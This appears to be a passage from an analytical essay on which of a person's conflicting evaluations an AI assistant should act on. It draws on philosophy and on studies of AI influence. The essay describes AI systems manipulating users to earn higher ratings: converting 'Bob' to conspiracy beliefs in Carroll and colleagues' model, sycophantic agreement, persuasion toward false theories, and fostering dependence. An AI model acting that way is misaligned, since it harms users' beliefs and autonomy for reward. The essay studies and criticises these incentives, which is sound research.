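Connie Rosati raised a related problem in 1995. According to a review by Norlin (1995), she argued that a person's good must connect with what the person cares about. An adviser changed by so much experience might care about different things than Alice does, so it is unclear why Alice should listen. Rosati also argued that these theories identify people with their current motivations, and so cannot properly help someone whose ideals conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu (1997) replied that ideals are among a person's motivations, so if Alice wishes she were braver, her adviser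 can start from that wish.

Defenders have several replies to Sobel. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs Sobel's argument and concludes that it works only if the adviser must never make a mistake. In one of the defences Gwern collects, Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives two at a time and accepting a rough ranking, as people do with flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa doubts that anyone needs to adopt the viewpoint of a life to judge it.

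A comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, evidently by Yudkowsky, adds that living a life can make someone a worse judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, but that is no reason to give him any now. The comment also answers Sobel's worry that an adviser used to near-perfect lives might decide that an ordinary person would be better off dead. The adviser would reach that verdict by treating the ordinary life as a loss compared with its own. If it rated each outcome directly, it would count an improvement in an ordinary life as a gain.

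These replies are good enough for Alice's dinner, where the options are few and familiar. They help less with a decision to leave the village permanently, because different rough methods could give opposite answers and we couldn't tell which was closer to the truth.

### Different pictures of the same facts

In 1988 David Velleman criticised Brandt's theory because people can represent the same facts in many ways, which may affect their desires differently. Alice could learn about her risk from a table of figures or a film of a hospital ward. Both could be accurate, and the requirement to represent facts "vividly" doesn't determine which she should use. Using both would be fairer, but what she ends up wanting might then depend on which came first.

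For example, suppose Alice has no view of the dinner, so her rating starts at 0. She then considers two true accounts. One describes the illness she is risking and moves her rating halfway from its current value to −20. The other describes the evening with her friends and moves her rating halfway from its current value to +20.

| Order | After the first account | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Illness, then friends | −10 | +5 |
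| Friends, then illness | +10 | −5 |

She has the same information in both cases, but she ends up wanting the dinner in one and refusing it in the other. Going over the accounts repeatedly, as Brandt's procedure requires, would not settle her preference, because her rating would eventually swing between about +6.7 and −6.7.

A defender can answer that Alice is biased toward whichever account she considered last, and that a careful reasoner would consider both together. That is reasonable, but Alice would still have to decide how much weight to give each account. If she has no settled view about that, removing the bias will not give her one.

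Another possible reply is to try every order and accept only the preferences that come out the same each time. In this example, that would give no answer about the dinner. But if the account of her friends had moved her halfway towards +60 instead, she would have ended at +25 in one order and +5 in the other. Both are positive, so she could say that she wanted the dinner.

### Is there a rational agent inside the person?

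The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the term "preference purification" for economists' attempts to work out what a person would choose without errors of reasoning. Bernheim and Rangel's method of discarding mistaken choices is close to this. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that preference purification depends on an unsupported model of the mind, in which a rational agent with complete and consistent preferences is trapped inside a faulty psychological shell and the economist has to find out what the agent wants.

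In one experiment, some students received a coffee mug and stated the least money they would accept to give it back. Others, who had not received a mug, stated the least money they would choose over getting one. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the typical valuation was $7.12 in the first group and $3.12 in the second. It seems irrational for the wording to make such a difference, but that doesn't show whether the first figure is too high or the second too low.

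There is no obvious reason to expect slow, reflective thinking to have a complete set of preferences of its own, as it would need to if it were the inner agent. Reflective thinking, which psychologists often contrast with fast, automatic thinking, evolved later and may mainly help when automatic thinking runs into trouble.

Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but also has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and every published fact in his memory. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. If nothing he values determines how to weigh that pleasure against that benefit, being cleverer won't help him choose. He could take whichever is at the front without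 making any mistake, so correcting all of Joe's errors might leave Joe just as easily swayed by the display.

Hausman replied that purification does not need an inner agent. He described a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for her and regrets every one. Her other attitudes, he argued, are enough to show that she would choose fruit over cake if she were rational. In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that Hausman did not fully endorse the approach they criticised.

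His example is convincing because so many of the woman's other attitudes support the same conclusion. Consistency alone would not support it, since she could also become consistent by keeping the cake and giving up her concern for her health. Her regret is a reason to think she would rather give up the cake. In the first version of Alice's story, her other attitudes similarly support January's answer. In the fourth they no longer do, because Alice can know the risk, choose the dinner and have no regrets.

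### Preferences that people make up when asked

Perhaps the students had no price for the mug in mind until someone asked. Psychologists call preferences formed this way constructed. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. If people were reporting a ranking they already had, choosing and pricing should have produced the same order.

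Even an expert can find that his preferences conflict. The statistician Leonard Savage first preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. Let u be the value of the smaller prize to him, v the value of the larger, and 0 the value of winning nothing. His two preferences then require

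u > 0.1v + 0.89u, so 0.11u > 0.1v, and

0.1v > 0.11u.

Savage's two preferences were inconsistent, so he had broken the rules of his own theory. He rewrote the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets, which made it easier to see that the options differed in the same way in both choices. He then decided that his second preference was a mistake. His theory required him to give up one of the preferences, but he had to decide for himself which one.

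This does not mean that all preferences are arbitrary. Infante and colleagues accept that customers would rather pay less for the same energy, even if complicated tariffs lead them to choose a more expensive supplier. People can also make up their minds well or badly, and Savage did it well by looking at the problem another way and asking which answer he could stand by. But he may have formed a preference rather than uncovered one. If Alice has no settled view, an assistant that helps her think is partly responsible for the view she ends up with.

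### Why would a corrected preference matter?

Even if every person had a single idealised preference, it isn't obvious why anyone should satisfy it when it differs from what the person actually wants. Regan (1985) challenges Harsanyi on this point in *On Preferences and Promises*. In one case, Jones wants to go to Chicago to see his friend Brown, not knowing that Brown has moved to Los Angeles. Correcting Jones is easy to justify because the point of his trip was to see Brown.

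But suppose a woman wants artistic success for its own sake, though she came to want it only because she misunderstood as a child what would please her parents. Regan asks what good it would do her if others satisfied a preference she doesn't have instead of the one she does. One answer is that she would enjoy life more, but this assumes that enjoyment is what matters, the view that preference theories were meant to replace. She also might not enjoy life more, since careful thought could replace a wish she can fulfil with one she can't.

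David Enoch made a similar point in 2005 using a watch. People replace a weak battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch *made* it three o'clock by showing three, a weak battery would not matter. Likewise, if things are good for Alice simply because she wants them, it is unclear why her wants must meet special conditions.

A partial answer is that a person may be wrong about what they are choosing. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. A defender of true preferences can say that she wants the marriage she imagines, which this man cannot give her. That explains why facts matter, but not why a judgment made calmly should outweigh one made in grief, or why an ambition should count for less because it began with a childhood mistake.

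### Evaluations as evidence

Enoch's question is easier to answer if a person's evaluations are evidence of what is good for them, as a watch reading is evidence of the time. Infante and colleagues attribute to Hausman the view that people's preferences are usually good evidence of what makes their lives go well, although satisfying those preferences is not itself what makes them go well. Correcting errors then makes sense because errors make the evidence less reliable.

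The assistant could also treat Alice's requests as evidence of what is good for her, without having to find one perfect evaluation. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the dinner would be good for her. On an ordinary day, she would ask for it 80 per cent of the time if it would be good for her and 20 per cent of the time if it wouldn't, so her request raises the probability to 80 per cent. When she is in a bad mood, those figures are 80 and 60 per cent, so the same request is weaker evidence and raises the probability only to about 57 per cent.

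It is less clear what the evaluations are evidence of. Someone who tries ant larvae for the first time and likes them may have discovered a taste they already had or acquired a new one. In the fourth version of Alice's story, her two evaluations may both be accurate reports of different values, in which case their average would represent neither. The assistant could avoid this problem by treating her evaluations as evidence of what is good for her regardless of what she values, but it would then need a theory of a good life that she might reject.

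### Letting the person choose the corrections

Alice's meta-preferences could determine which corrections to apply. Yudkowsky similarly proposes that a person's volition should include only the desires they would want it to include. Someone who is glad to be guided by compassion but ashamed of acting from envy could ask an adviser to discount the envy and keep the compassion, although both are emotions.

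Alice's January instruction is a meta-preference, because it is about which of her later requests the assistant should act on. It gives the assistant a reason to discount a request she makes when upset, even if there is no general rule that calm people judge better. It does not cover what the assistant should do if her values change.

Meta-preferences can also be mistaken. Someone whose parents taught her that rest is laziness may wish she never wanted a day off, and an assistant that followed this wish would help her exhaust herself. It could ask what she would think of the wish if she were better informed, but then it would be idealising her preferences again. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that every such repair relies on judgments from outside the theory of preferences, including what counts as full information. The paper is right that a list of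 preferences cannot settle this by itself, but Alice can often settle it for her own case by saying which corrections she accepts.

### Reasons instead of rankings

Edelman and colleagues think AI needs a different way to represent what people care about. A ranking can record that Alice puts fish above a burger, but not whether she does so out of habit, because of social pressure or for her health. It also can't record why she cares about her health. They propose "thick models of value", which would separate values from impulses and addictions, represent shared values and norms, and include the reasons that connect values to one another. In one of their examples, an assistant realises that a user asking about health wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life.

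In Alice's case, such a model could change the diagnosis. If in January she wanted to be healthy mainly to have energy for her friends, the March dinner may serve the same value, and she and the assistant could look for a way for her to see her friends without harming her health. If she wanted a long life for its own sake and now cares less about it, the conflict remains, but the assistant would at least know what it is about.

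*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role and that the people they affect could agree on. A good assistant would then tell Alice when an article is false, for much the same reason that a good pharmacist would, without first working out all her preferences.

These proposals are promising, but Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical. Someone also has to decide what counts as a value and what is only an impulse. People may agree on how to classify compulsive scrolling but disagree about gambling or giving up a career for a religious vocation. A thick model would make those decisions easier to see and dispute than a ranking would.

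### If the mind does not divide neatly

To correct only a person's false belief, an AI has to separate that belief from the rest of the person. The comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests predicting the person's choices with a model that keeps beliefs and values separate, then replacing the person's beliefs with the AI's. Someone about to drink bleach by mistake would then get water.

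*Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023), an essay by the AI company Conjecture, questions whether people's beliefs, values and ways of deciding are separate. For example, people often resist evidence that threatens their political values. Researchers could add a correction for each such bias, but Conjecture thinks the need for so many corrections suggests that the three are entangled from the start. In the essay's example, a colleague questions someone's plan for a new tool, and the person's beliefs about whether the tool would work are mixed up with their pride in the idea. With effort they can separate the two and consider the criticism fairly, but only for this plan, and they may be just as defensive about the next.

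If Conjecture is right, the four sources can still describe four ways Alice's evaluation might change, even though they can't be four parts of her mind. On this reading, her request rests on a false belief if she would withdraw it after learning the facts and would agree that the facts were the reason. It comes from a mood if she would withdraw it once she had calmed down and would be glad that nobody had acted on it. An assistant can be right about either without knowing how her brain stores beliefs.

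The classification works best when a correction changes little else about the person. Alice can stop believing one article and remain much the same, so it makes sense to ask what she would want if she did. The woman who avoids pork for religious reasons would change much more if she lost her faith. Whether she then ate pork might depend on how she lost it, so she may have no single true preference about pork for an assistant to find.

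## What happens when an AI optimises one evaluation over the others?

In all four versions of Alice's story, something other than the assistant changed her mind. But if developers train an assistant to earn high evaluations, changing her mind may be one way to earn them. In Carroll and colleagues' mathematical model of this problem, the choice of which evaluation to optimise also determines which changes in the person the training rewards.

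### A person whose reward function can change

Engineers usually describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the situations that can arise, the actions the AI can take, the probability of each situation following each action, and one reward function that scores every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score.

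Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a set of them, one R_θ for each cognitive state θ that the person could be in. The AI's actions can now change the person as well as the situation. To find the policy that is best according to one state, they score every step with that state's reward function, even steps that take place while the person is in a different state:

E[R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + … + R_θ(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)].

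H is the horizon, the number of steps over which the scores are added up.

Sometimes one policy is best according to every state the person could reach. Alice might enjoy a hot dinner more on bad days than on good days, but if she always prefers it to a cold dinner, the assistant should serve it either way. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no policy is best according to every state. Someone then has to decide which state's evaluation counts, even if every reward function is known exactly.

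### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI chooses at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them turns him into a believer, and leaving him alone returns him to his original state. Bob scores these actions very differently depending on which state he is in.

| | AI shows him conspiracies | AI leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Converted Bob | 100 | −100 |

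No policy is best according to both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

An AI could score each step by the state Bob is in at that step. Over two steps, leaving him alone scores 10 + 10 = 20, while converting him scores −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 30, while converting him scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An AI that planned three steps ahead would therefore convert him, even though he objects when it starts.

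A stronger objection would only delay this. If original Bob scored the first exposure at −10,000, converting him would still give a higher total over 113 or more steps, because each later step would score 90 points more than if he were left alone. He could exaggerate his objection further, but converted Bob could then exaggerate his approval, and so on indefinitely.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for people with two possible reward functions who cannot change back. If the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, then over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises the moment-by-moment score will change the person. The score lost while changing them is limited, but the gain continues at every later step.

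Under one definition, an objective creates an influence incentive when every policy that maximises it makes the person's cognitive states develop differently from how they would if the AI did nothing. This definition doesn't require the AI to intend the change.

Converted Bob's 100 and original Bob's 10 may not be on the same scale, so the higher score doesn't show that the AI was right to convert him. Suppose a person gives a score of 5 when the AI leaves them alone and 0 when it influences them, and that after being influenced they give 25 and 20 instead. In both states, they would rather the AI left them alone. But influencing them and then leaving them alone totals 0 + 25 = 25 over two steps, compared with 5 + 5 = 10 for leaving them alone throughout. An AI that maximises the total would therefore override a preference the person holds in both states, only because they give higher scores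 after being influenced.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including scoring each step by the person's current state. The table shows what an AI would do under each objective if it started with original Bob and planned for three steps.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What the AI does with Bob | Closest practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment-by-moment | The person at each step | Converts him | Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time |
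| Final | The person at the end | Converts him | RLHF, if each word is a step |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Learning preferences once, then training on long conversations |
| Natural-drift | The person as they would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | Experimental recommender systems |
| Constrained | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | None |
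| Short-sighted | The person now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Most recommender systems, and RLHF if each reply is a step |
| Privileged | One chosen state throughout | Depends on the chosen state | Methods that correct for cognitive biases |
| Acceptable to every self | Every state, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | None |

The matches to existing practice are rough, because real feedback usually mixes many people and many states.

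People often judge better in hindsight, which makes their final evaluation an appealing objective, but the AI can also change them before they give it. Converted Bob would score even a single exposure at 100, so an AI with this objective has an incentive to convert him even if it plans only one step ahead. Similarly, RLHF raters usually read a whole answer before judging it, and by then its flattery or confident tone may have swayed them. The hindsight training in the shopping study avoided this problem by using predicted outcomes.

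Optimising the initial evaluation can make an AI preserve the preferences a person started with, although it seems safer because the AI gains nothing from the person's later approval. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when developers learn his preferences, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy content, and if he loses interest for some unrelated reason, it will convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Learning his preferences again later may not help, because as a believer he would ask for more of the same.

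Satisfying the initial evaluation can even require changing the person. In another of their examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the AI can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. He now drinks as much as he first wanted, but he is worried and dissatisfied, and he scores his situation at −5, down from −1 before the AI stepped in. Parfit's would-be poet presents the same problem.

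The natural-drift objective uses the evaluations the person would have come to hold without the AI. This allows for change, but not for changes that only the AI could help them make. If someone overcame a fear of crowds with a therapy chatbot, this objective would score their new social life by the standards they would have held if they were still afraid. It would also still lead the AI to push the poet to write, since he would have kept his ambition if the AI had left him alone.

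Under the constrained objective, the AI is not allowed to change how the person's states develop. This rules out manipulation, but also much of what a tutor or therapist is meant to do. In most of the examples, the only policy allowed is to do nothing, which can itself be hard to define for a system such as a news feed that has to show something.

Under the privileged objective, someone chooses one state of the person, and the AI scores everything by the person's evaluations in that state. Coherent extrapolated volition is an example, with a wiser version of the person as the chosen state. The objective works well if the chosen state leads to good behaviour, but it doesn't specify how to choose that state.

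The last objective allows a policy only if the person, in every state they could reach, would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the allowed policies, the AI picks one that it cannot improve by the person's judgment in one state without making it worse by their judgment in another. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but now and in either career, they would rather be a cook or a teacher than stay stuck. The AI may therefore encourage either career.

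This is the most cautious of the objectives that still allow beneficial influence, and it does not require comparing numbers between states. But the person's evaluation in a single state can block a policy they would prefer in all the others, even if they would reach that state only through manipulation. The objective works in Taylor's case because all the evaluations agree on the worst outcome, but Bob's evaluations in his two states agree on nothing, so the AI can only leave him alone.

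### Longer and shorter horizons

A short-sighted AI leaves original Bob alone because converting him loses 110 points now and gains points only later. A short horizon also prevents an AI from learning slow forms of influence, such as building a habit over weeks. Some researchers have therefore proposed keeping AI systems short-sighted.

But some influence benefits the AI immediately. Suppose a misleading headline gets three clicks today and an accurate one gets two, but readers who feel cheated click only once a day afterwards. With a one-day horizon, the AI would choose the misleading headline. Over three days, that headline leads to 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 clicks, while accurate headlines every day get 6, so a longer horizon would discourage the AI from using it on the first day. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

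Getting readers addicted takes more than a day, so the same longer horizon could make it worthwhile. No single horizon is sure to remove both incentives. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influencing the person is optimal exactly when the horizon is odd.

It can also be unclear how far ahead a system is trained to optimise. A video service might choose recommendations one at a time, each time picking the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers keep retraining such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will arrive at the same policy as a system that plans the whole session.

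### Assistants that hold people to their old values

Lock-in can also happen gradually, with an assistant that keeps learning about its user. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates people whose values change with their circumstances. At each step, an assistant moves its estimate of the person's values a fraction λ of the way towards their actual values. The person's values move a fraction w of the way towards values that would suit their present circumstances, and a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's estimate.

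The full model also includes the influence of friends and random changes. Without these, if the values that suit the person's circumstances change at a steady speed v, the person's own values will trail them by

(v/w)(1 + α/λ).

Without an assistant, the gap would be v/w. If α is 0.2 and λ is 0.05, the assistant makes the gap five times as large, because it keeps pulling the person towards an outdated picture of themselves. If λ is 0.5, the gap is only 1.4 times as large. The person may not notice. In the model, people use an assistant more when it matches their values, so the person and the assistant can agree while both lose touch with the world.

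Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt to their users as they change. That would help someone whose circumstances have changed but would not protect Bob, because an assistant that adapts quickly will adopt his new values even if an AI instilled them. The model also assumes that circumstances determine which values serve a person best. A dissident in an oppressive society would disagree, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting society can be morally necessary.

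### Diana has the same numbers as Bob

Diana is the tired woman on the couch whose AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and peace and quiet at 10. Once she has energy, she scores a nudge at 100 and peace and quiet at −100, even when she is judging times when she is tired. Diana's table is the same as Bob's, with "nudges her" in place of "shows him conspiracies".

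An objective that uses only these numbers must therefore treat Bob and Diana alike. An AI that optimises the initial, natural-drift, constrained, short-sighted or acceptable-to-every-self objective leaves Bob alone, but it also leaves Diana on the couch. An AI that optimises the moment-by-moment or final objective gets Diana exercising, but it also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. For the sake of argument, Carroll and colleagues side with original Bob and energetic Diana. If both verdicts are right, no rule based on the numbers alone can give the right answer in both cases.

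Bob may mind conspiracies more than Diana minds a nudge, but their scores might not show it, because scores also depend on how people use the scale, and someone who is exhausted may object very strongly. Measuring the strength of their feelings more accurately would not necessarily help, because converted Bob could feel as strongly as anyone.

The cases differ in where the disagreement comes from. Converted Bob's approval is based on false beliefs that the AI gave him, and he might withdraw it if he learned the facts. Diana has no false beliefs, but her objection comes from a passing bodily state, and she will live with the effects of exercising or not exercising long after it ends. This favours her energetic self, but only moderately, because having energy is also a passing state. If she had decided after long thought that she values idle evenings more than fitness, the trainer should respect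 that, even if she gave the same scores.

An AI therefore needs information that the reward functions do not contain, such as whether the conspiracy theories are true, how the person came to change, what part the AI played in that, and what the person thinks of the change.

### Changing what people believe

AI systems can change people's beliefs about conspiracies. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discuss it with an AI. They instructed the AI to argue either for or against the theory. A fact-checking model rated 91 per cent of the theories false.

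The first experiment involved 1,092 people and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 and began at about 55 on average. The AI that argued for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and the one that argued against it lowered belief by 12.1. The sizes of these changes did not differ significantly. The ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards, had similar effects.

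Participants also preferred the AI that promoted the theory. They rated its arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the AI that argued against the theory. They found it more collaborative and said it gave them more new information. A developer who used these ratings for training would have rewarded the AI for misleading people.

Unlike converted Bob, the participants did not stay converted. After the researchers revealed the deception and rebutted the false claims in a second conversation, participants' belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the correction came straight away, so the experiment does not show how well a correction would work on someone who had held the belief for months.

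Simple precautions also helped. When Costello and colleagues instructed the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by 4.6 points when arguing for a theory, but still lowered it by 11.0 when arguing against one. A later model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. The 4.6-point rise is still a concern because only about 6 per cent of the claims behind it were clearly false, which suggests that an AI can mislead people somewhat with mostly accurate claims.

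### Agreement and attachment

The AI in those experiments was following instructions to persuade, but assistants may also change how people judge a situation simply by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but on average the models told the writer they were not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

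In one of the paper's experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with either an agreeable AI or a less agreeable one. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the agreeable AI rated themselves about one point more in the right. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They trusted the AI more and were keener to use it again. One reason may be that it said less about the other person and their point of view. The researchers measured these effects only once, straight after the conversation, so we do not know whether the participants later regretted not apologising.

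Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people for longer. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 had only one conversation. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, so that some versions acted warm and eager for a relationship and others acted cool and formal.

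In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points. Participants never found the warm versions more helpful. Over the month, they grew sadder when conversations ended, especially those with warm versions, although most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. They also came to feel less understood. Four weeks of conversations did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health.

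Kirk and colleagues distinguish between liking an experience and wanting more of it. Short-term ratings, which developers typically use in training, overestimated how much people would like the warm versions of the AI later, although people still liked them slightly more than the others at the end of the month. Optimising for a longer-term score would correct this only if the score measured liking. If it counted how often people came back, their growing attachment could raise the score even while they enjoyed the conversations less.

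### When people notice, and when they do not

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to look for harmful influence in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In one pattern, Claude confirmed a user's suspicion that relatives or government agencies were watching them, and the user built on each confirmation. The researchers also looked for conversations in which users handed over their moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these problems, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

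They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. But ratings were well below average when the conversation showed signs that users had actually acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the assistant wrote. Many of these users expressed regret, in phrases such as "it wasn't me". Ratings stayed above average when there were signs that users had adopted false beliefs.

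This makes hindsight less useful as a safeguard than the shopping study might suggest. Buyers in that study found out whether their television had the feature they needed, and their ratings fell. A person who now falsely believes that their family is spying on them may never find out that they are wrong. If developers trained an AI on later ratings, it would probably learn to avoid writing messages that people regret, but the training would still reward it for creating false beliefs that people keep.

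The evidence that users' opinions reverse is weaker here than in the shopping study or the four-week experiment, because Sharma and colleagues compared ratings from different conversations instead of following the same people. They also could observe regret only if the user returned to the conversation and expressed it.

Training does not necessarily pass these ratings on to the AI unchanged. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select the best. The selected replies were about as likely to be disempowering as replies picked at random. The reward model therefore neither favoured disempowering replies, as users apparently did, nor selected against them.

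## What should an AI do when it cannot tell?

Even an assistant with no incentive to influence Alice has to answer her, usually without knowing why she changed her mind. The four versions of her story suggest how it should respond when it does know, at least if the decision mainly affects the person making it.

| Why the evaluations disagree | Which has the stronger claim | What respects it | The harm if the assistant wrongly assumes this cause |
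|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | The better-informed one, whether earlier or later | Inform the person, then let them decide | It lectures someone who knows the facts and has other reasons |
| Cognitive bias | The one the person stands by after seeing the choice another way | Reframe the choice, and keep to an earlier instruction if doubt remains | It treats a taste for present pleasure as a mistake |
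| Passing state | Usually the one that fits how the person will feel when the consequences arrive | Attend to the feeling, wait, and honour an instruction meant for such times | It withholds comfort or delays a justified complaint |
| Changed values | The present one | Confirm the change once, then follow it | It acts on an error or impulse and may record it as permanent |

The assistant can't use the same response for a bad day and a false article, because waiting until tomorrow won't correct the article. Some mistakes also last longer than others. If the assistant mistakes a mood for a change of values, it may keep suggesting burgers on days when Alice is calm and doesn't want them.

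### One decision with invented numbers

Suppose the assistant gives a 20 per cent probability to a false belief, 30 per cent to a bias, 30 per cent to a mood and 20 per cent to a change of values. These probabilities and the losses below are invented, and the losses are in the same points as Alice's ratings. Alice loses 10 points if she has a meal that she should not have had, and 5 if she misses a dinner with her friends that she truly values. Every response except ordering at once also annoys her, which is a loss of 1 point.

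The assistant has four options:

- **Order now.** This costs 10 unless her values have changed.
- **Ask first.** The assistant reminds her of the January instruction, asks what has changed and corrects any mistake she mentions. It still ends up ordering wrongly 10 per cent of the time if the cause is a false belief, 20 per cent if it is a bias and 30 per cent if it is a mood.
- **Wait.** The assistant takes the order tomorrow morning, for that evening, if she still wants it. By then the bias and the mood have lost their hold, but she still believes the article. If her values have changed, she misses tonight's dinner.
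- **Refuse for good.** This prevents every mistaken order, but if her values have changed, she misses tonight's dinner and four later ones.

| | False belief (20%) | Bias (30%) | Mood (30%) | Changed values (20%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Ask first | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Wait | 11 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Refuse for good | 1 | 1 | 1 | 26 | 6.0 |

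The expected loss from asking is 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.7. Asking has the lowest expected loss even though it is not the best response in any column, because it is never very bad, while each of the other responses would be a serious mistake in at least one version.

Better evidence about the cause can change which action is best. If Alice has just described a terrible day, the assistant might raise the probability of a mood to 70 per cent and lower the other three causes to 10 per cent each. Waiting is then better than asking, with an expected loss of 2.5 rather than 3.4, because people in a strong mood often give answers they would not give the next day. If the other three causes keep their relative probabilities, ordering without asking is best only when the assistant is at least 87 per cent sure that her values have changed.

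The stakes matter because a question is equally annoying whether the possible harm is large or small. If Alice had asked for a biscuit, and every harm except annoyance were a twentieth as large, the expected harm would be 0.4 from ordering and about 1.1 from asking. Questioning her about every biscuit would therefore do her a disservice. With these probabilities, ordering at once is best whenever the stakes are less than about a sixth of those in the table.

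A mistake that Alice can undo has much the same effect as a smaller one. She can't undo eating a burger, but she could cancel a meal subscription before the first delivery. If cancelling would spare her at least 84 per cent of the harm, the assistant should simply place the order and tell her how to cancel.

When the stakes are high, it may be better for the assistant to ask twice, tonight and again tomorrow. This annoys her twice, and she misses tonight's dinner if her values have changed, but it catches the biases and moods that one conversation misses. For the burger, the loss from asking twice is 3.2, slightly more than from asking once. If every loss except annoyance were ten times as large, the total would be 14 for asking twice and 18 for asking once. Asking twice is also better for the burger if her friends can meet tomorrow instead, because waiting then does almost no harm. The same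 reasoning supports holding a resignation letter overnight, since the person can usually still resign in the morning.

The table assumes that Alice doesn't order the food herself. If she does, refusing prevents nothing and has a loss of 9.0, the highest of any response. The table also assumes that she thinks about the question before answering. People who face many such questions learn to press "yes" without reading. If Alice did that every time, asking would also have a loss of 9.0. Asking is better than waiting only if she thinks properly about the question at least about four times in five, so an assistant should ask only about decisions that need it.

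Any calculation like this includes value judgments in its penalties. Giving a burger on a bad day a penalty of 10 points assumes that it would not really comfort her. If it would be as good for her as the dinner with friends, the penalties in the mood column would match those for changed values in every row except refusing for good. There, the penalty would depend on how many bad days lay ahead. Asking would still have the lowest penalty, at 1.8, compared with 5.0 for ordering at once and 5.5 for waiting. This is a practical reason to ask when people disagree about which evaluation should count.

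### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. They should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. But *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they should also try to understand what people want instead of following instructions word for word.

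*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the part of the Spec closest to Alice's case, which concerns regret. A user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email, or realise that a harder choice better serves their deeper commitments. The model can raise such points and help the user think them over, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. According to the Spec, a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency.

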